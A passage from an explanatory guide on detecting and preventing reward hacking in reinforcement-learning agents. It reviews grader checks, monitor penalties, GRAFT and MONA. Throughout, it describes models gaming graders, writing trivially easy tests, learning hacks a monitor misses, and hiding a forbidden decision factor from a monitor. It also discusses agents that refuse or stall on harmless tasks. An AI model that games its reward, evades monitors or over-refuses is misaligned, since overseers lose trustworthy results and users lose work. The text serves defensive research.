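If no better grader exists, the designer can reword the agent's answers without changing their content and score them again. Tiwari and colleagues did this with answers from the Skywork run on new problems. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, but rewording reduced the trained policy's score to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. On ordinary solutions, rewording had lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used different versions of the grader, but the contrast suggests that designers should run this test on the trained policy's answers.

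### Harmless tasks and new seeds

A safety score can improve because the agent does less. The designer should run every checkpoint on harmless tasks and count refusals, needless requests for confirmation and unfinished work. If breaches fall but any of these counts rises, the result is bad. The sample also has to be large enough, since an agent that refuses none of 100 harmless tasks could still have a true refusal rate of almost 3%.

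Heath (2026) gives an extreme example in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a study of MONA, a training method that rewards each action separately. In a small grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. When a trained classifier gave the approval scores, the best agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

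The designer should then repeat the whole run with new random seeds. If a particular hack emerges in one run out of five on average, the chance of missing it is 80% with one run, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The result is bad if a hack appears in only some runs, or if the spread between runs is as large as the improvement, as it was for some safety measures in MOSAIC's repeated runs. The designer should not just keep the best-looking run, because it may contain a hack that the tests missed.

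### Reading the trajectories that improved fastest

Finally, the designer should find the tasks whose average reward rose most between two checkpoints and read attempts from both. Gaming often produces sudden gains, so these attempts are more likely to contain it than a random sample. Later attempts that score higher are a sign of gaming if no informed reader would call them better.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes three examples of reward gaming from training on mathematics. In one, the policy appended an easier problem to its answer and the grader scored that problem instead, so the policy earned perfect marks while its test accuracy was near zero. In another, the policy split simple operations into many steps to increase the share that were correct. Under a different scoring rule, it put the entire solution into one step, so one favourable verdict earned the full step reward. Other signs of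 gaming include loops that collect step bonuses and the empty reasoning that RUBAS penalises. An invoice agent might pad its record with permission checks irrelevant to the payment.

A reader can find only what they recognise as wrong. The five checks also don't show why an agent behaves well, so they can't rule out the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.

### Penalties for detected misbehaviour

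A designer who finds that an agent is gaming the reward may add a *monitor* (a classifier or rule that flags misbehaviour) and subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged trajectory. Whether this works depends on the kinds of errors the monitor makes.

Suppose a breach raises the average task reward by 0.3, and the penalty for a flagged breach is 2. If the monitor misses a quarter of breaches at random, the average penalty is 1.5, so every kind of breach still lowers the total reward. But if the monitor always misses one kind of breach, that kind goes unpenalized and still gains 0.3. Training then removes the breaches that the monitor detects and can make the others more common. The number of flagged breaches falls to zero in both cases, so the designer needs an outside grader with different weaknesses to tell the two cases apart.

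*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the misbehaviour that the monitor misses can multiply like resistant bacteria. The paper also reports a case in which the penalty probably did not cause the hidden misbehaviour. A model made loan decisions while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced decisions that depended on nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The outcome was much the same in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Hidden misbehaviour is therefore not always a response to the monitor, and removing the penalty will not always stop it.

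### GRAFT: confining the misbehaviour to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor without making it part of the reward. Its method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of new parameters to every layer. One set is for behaviour the developer wants to keep, and the other is disposable. Both are active while the policy attempts its training tasks.

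- When the monitor does not flag a trajectory, the update changes both sets.
- When the monitor flags a trajectory, the update changes only the disposable set, at twice the usual strength.
- After training, the developer deletes the disposable set.

At the same time, the model usually trains on *anchor* tasks where it cannot hack the reward. The disposable parameters are switched off for these tasks, so the other parameters learn to work without them. Flagged trajectories keep their full reward, so the policy gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor misses.

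GRAFT also changes the GRPO baseline. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and one honest failure with a reward of 0. Under ordinary GRPO, the hacks raise the average to 0.75, which gives the honest success an advantage of +0.5 and the failure −1.5. GRAFT averages only the two unflagged rewards, so the honest attempts get +1 and −1. This keeps hacks from inflating the baseline used to update the parameters that are kept after training.

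The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model returned a solution and the code that tested it, and earned the full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected one of them.

| Training | Attempts that contained a hack |
|---|---|
| None beyond the initial imitation of examples | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected hacks | About 26% |
| Both sets updated on every trajectory, then one deleted | About 22% |
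| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the hack the monitor could detect, but the policy learned another that the monitor could not. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that this model never cheated. The third row shows that deleting parameters is not enough unless the updates first went to the right parameters. On puzzles that allowed no cheating, GRAFT also raised the success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. These results are averages of eight runs for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

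It is less clear why GRAFT reduces hacks that the monitor never flags, since those still update both sets. On the puzzles, the policy used the detected hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. Once it could earn full reward that way, it had little to gain from finding another hack. But in some smaller experiments the policy kept using undetected hacks during training, and GRAFT still suppressed them. The disposable set may already make such hacks likely, leaving less for an update to change, or it may absorb most of the change. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for both explanations is limited.

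The smaller experiments used a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. GRAFT produced less hacking than any other tested method and improved task performance over the untrained model, though a penalty often improved it more. Here the anchor tasks were the same tasks with a penalty for flagged hacks, so the monitor partly influenced the reward. Without anchor tasks, performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the untrained model in another. GRAFT also performed poorly when the reward favoured hacking so strongly that the policy stopped attempting tasks honestly. Since GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, it had no honest successes to learn from.

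Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding trajectories, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the one trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 tasks, while one trained on data with every hack removed cheated on roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most methods led to few hacks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, with one run per method.

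The evidence does not yet cover a typical office agent. The reinforcement learning experiments used single-turn tasks, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and monitors with simple blind spots rather than language-model judges. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT and needed no monitor during training. GRAFT also depends on labels, and a related method without labelled hacks suppressed only about 63% of hacking, according to the forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* Because GRAFT lets the policy misbehave throughout training, an invoice agent would have to train in a sandbox without real suppliers' files.

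### MONA: stopping later reward from reaching earlier actions

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which rewards count toward an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the training target for the action at turn t is the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T.

MONA replaces this with

immediate reward_t + approval_t.

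The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a written rule, but must not base the approval on the action's actual outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer recognises each action as useful when the agent takes it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a two-step task. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A judge scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem thoroughly. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The judge's score counted for a tenth as much.

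Suppose both easy and thorough tests get full marks for quality, and the model's programs pass 100% of easy tests but 60% of thorough ones. The training target for writing the tests is then:

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because the reward for the program also reinforces the earlier step of writing the tests. MONA removes that incentive, but it does not favour thorough tests, because the judge's score does not depend on coverage.

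As predicted, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high reward by writing correct but overly simple tests, and its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its programs did better on the hidden tests. This pattern held over ten runs of each method. The two methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether later reward reached the earlier step. The model was already too good at these problems to leave room for improvement, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setup somewhat artificial.

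MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacks*, in which the agent needs at least two actions to get an undeserved reward. The easy tests are one example, because they lead to reward only when the model writes the program. Opening the unauthorised file to get a supplier's bank details is another, because the reward comes only with the later payment. Under MONA, that payment gives the agent no incentive to open the file, but the agent may still learn to open it if the overseer approves.

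The model can still earn reward from a single action that deceives the overseer. In the programming task, it sometimes wrote code that handled only the tests it could see. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an action the overseer likes may accidentally set up a later hack, and that a model may pursue hacks for reasons other than the reward.

### Why this dense reward is different

MONA's reward is dense, but it is not designed to help the agent learn the outcome reward faster. Counting successful continuations, dividing the final reward among turns and potential-based shaping all keep the outcome as the target, so they also keep any advantage the outcome reward gives to a breach.

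The source of the approval matters as much as the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward the best policy would earn, MONA finds a policy optimal for the original reward. That policy may exploit any loophole in the reward. In another version of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the agent's summary. The hidden use of nationality returned, even though the agent still learned from only one step at a time.

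Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes can also reduce performance, because the agent will not learn a brilliant plan if the overseer cannot see why the plan's early actions are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second match game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be excellent. The loan task was designed so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. MONA followed the rule against using nationality and reached roughly the best score possible without it, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by breaking the rule.

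The agent loses more performance when the approval is poor. In the original results that Heath re-examined, from the grid game with the camera, an agent trained with ideal approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never cheated, while ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating 91.5% of the time. Heath's figure of 11.9% came from a learned approval model and a single run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might have improved the agent or revealed new cheating.

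In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for systems at the time, because monitoring could probably still catch hacks before they did serious harm. That advice needs revisiting, since Ward and colleagues now cite a 2026 OpenAI incident as an example of reward hacking with real-world consequences.

### Does approval make the agent safer or move the gaming?

The research organisation Ought (2022) argued that supervising an agent's process removes the risk of gamed outcome measures and also allows training on long tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe. In *MONA*, a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that single actions are easier to judge than long plans. A single action also gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, and the developer can choose steps small enough to limit the harm each one can do. The post *Thoughts on process-based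 supervision* presents essentially the same idea more modestly, as a way to avoid accidentally rewarding directly dangerous behaviour.

A commenter on the MONA post objected that training would "hack the judges", producing actions that look good to them but do not accomplish the task. Someone replied that an overseer who approves a wrong click can approve going back at the next turn, so mistakes should make a weak agent inefficient rather than useless. They also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. Another commenter argued that it is easier to fool a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step.

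The objection is partly right. Farquhar and colleagues' incentive analysis shows that a MONA agent still has reason to influence the approval of its current action, and Tiwari and colleagues' results show that a learned step grader can fail badly when policies are trained against it. But each of those policies wrote one complete answer and received one combined score, so the experiment did not compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. The empty stock sentence was a single-step hack, which MONA is not meant to prevent.

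The programming and loan experiments are better evidence on multi-step hacks because they kept the rewards fixed and changed only whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions. They support the claim that MONA removes an incentive to exploit later rewards, but they do not establish that the remaining gaming is easier to detect. Farquhar and colleagues defend that second claim mainly by argument. Testing it would require training against the same overseer for much longer and having an outside grader check the approved actions.

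How easily an overseer can catch the invoice agent breaking the rules depends largely on the size of a step. If each step is one tool call, the overseer can refuse to approve opening the supplier's file. If a step covers an afternoon of invoices, the agent can open the file and use its contents within the same step, and the overseer has to find the breach in a long record.
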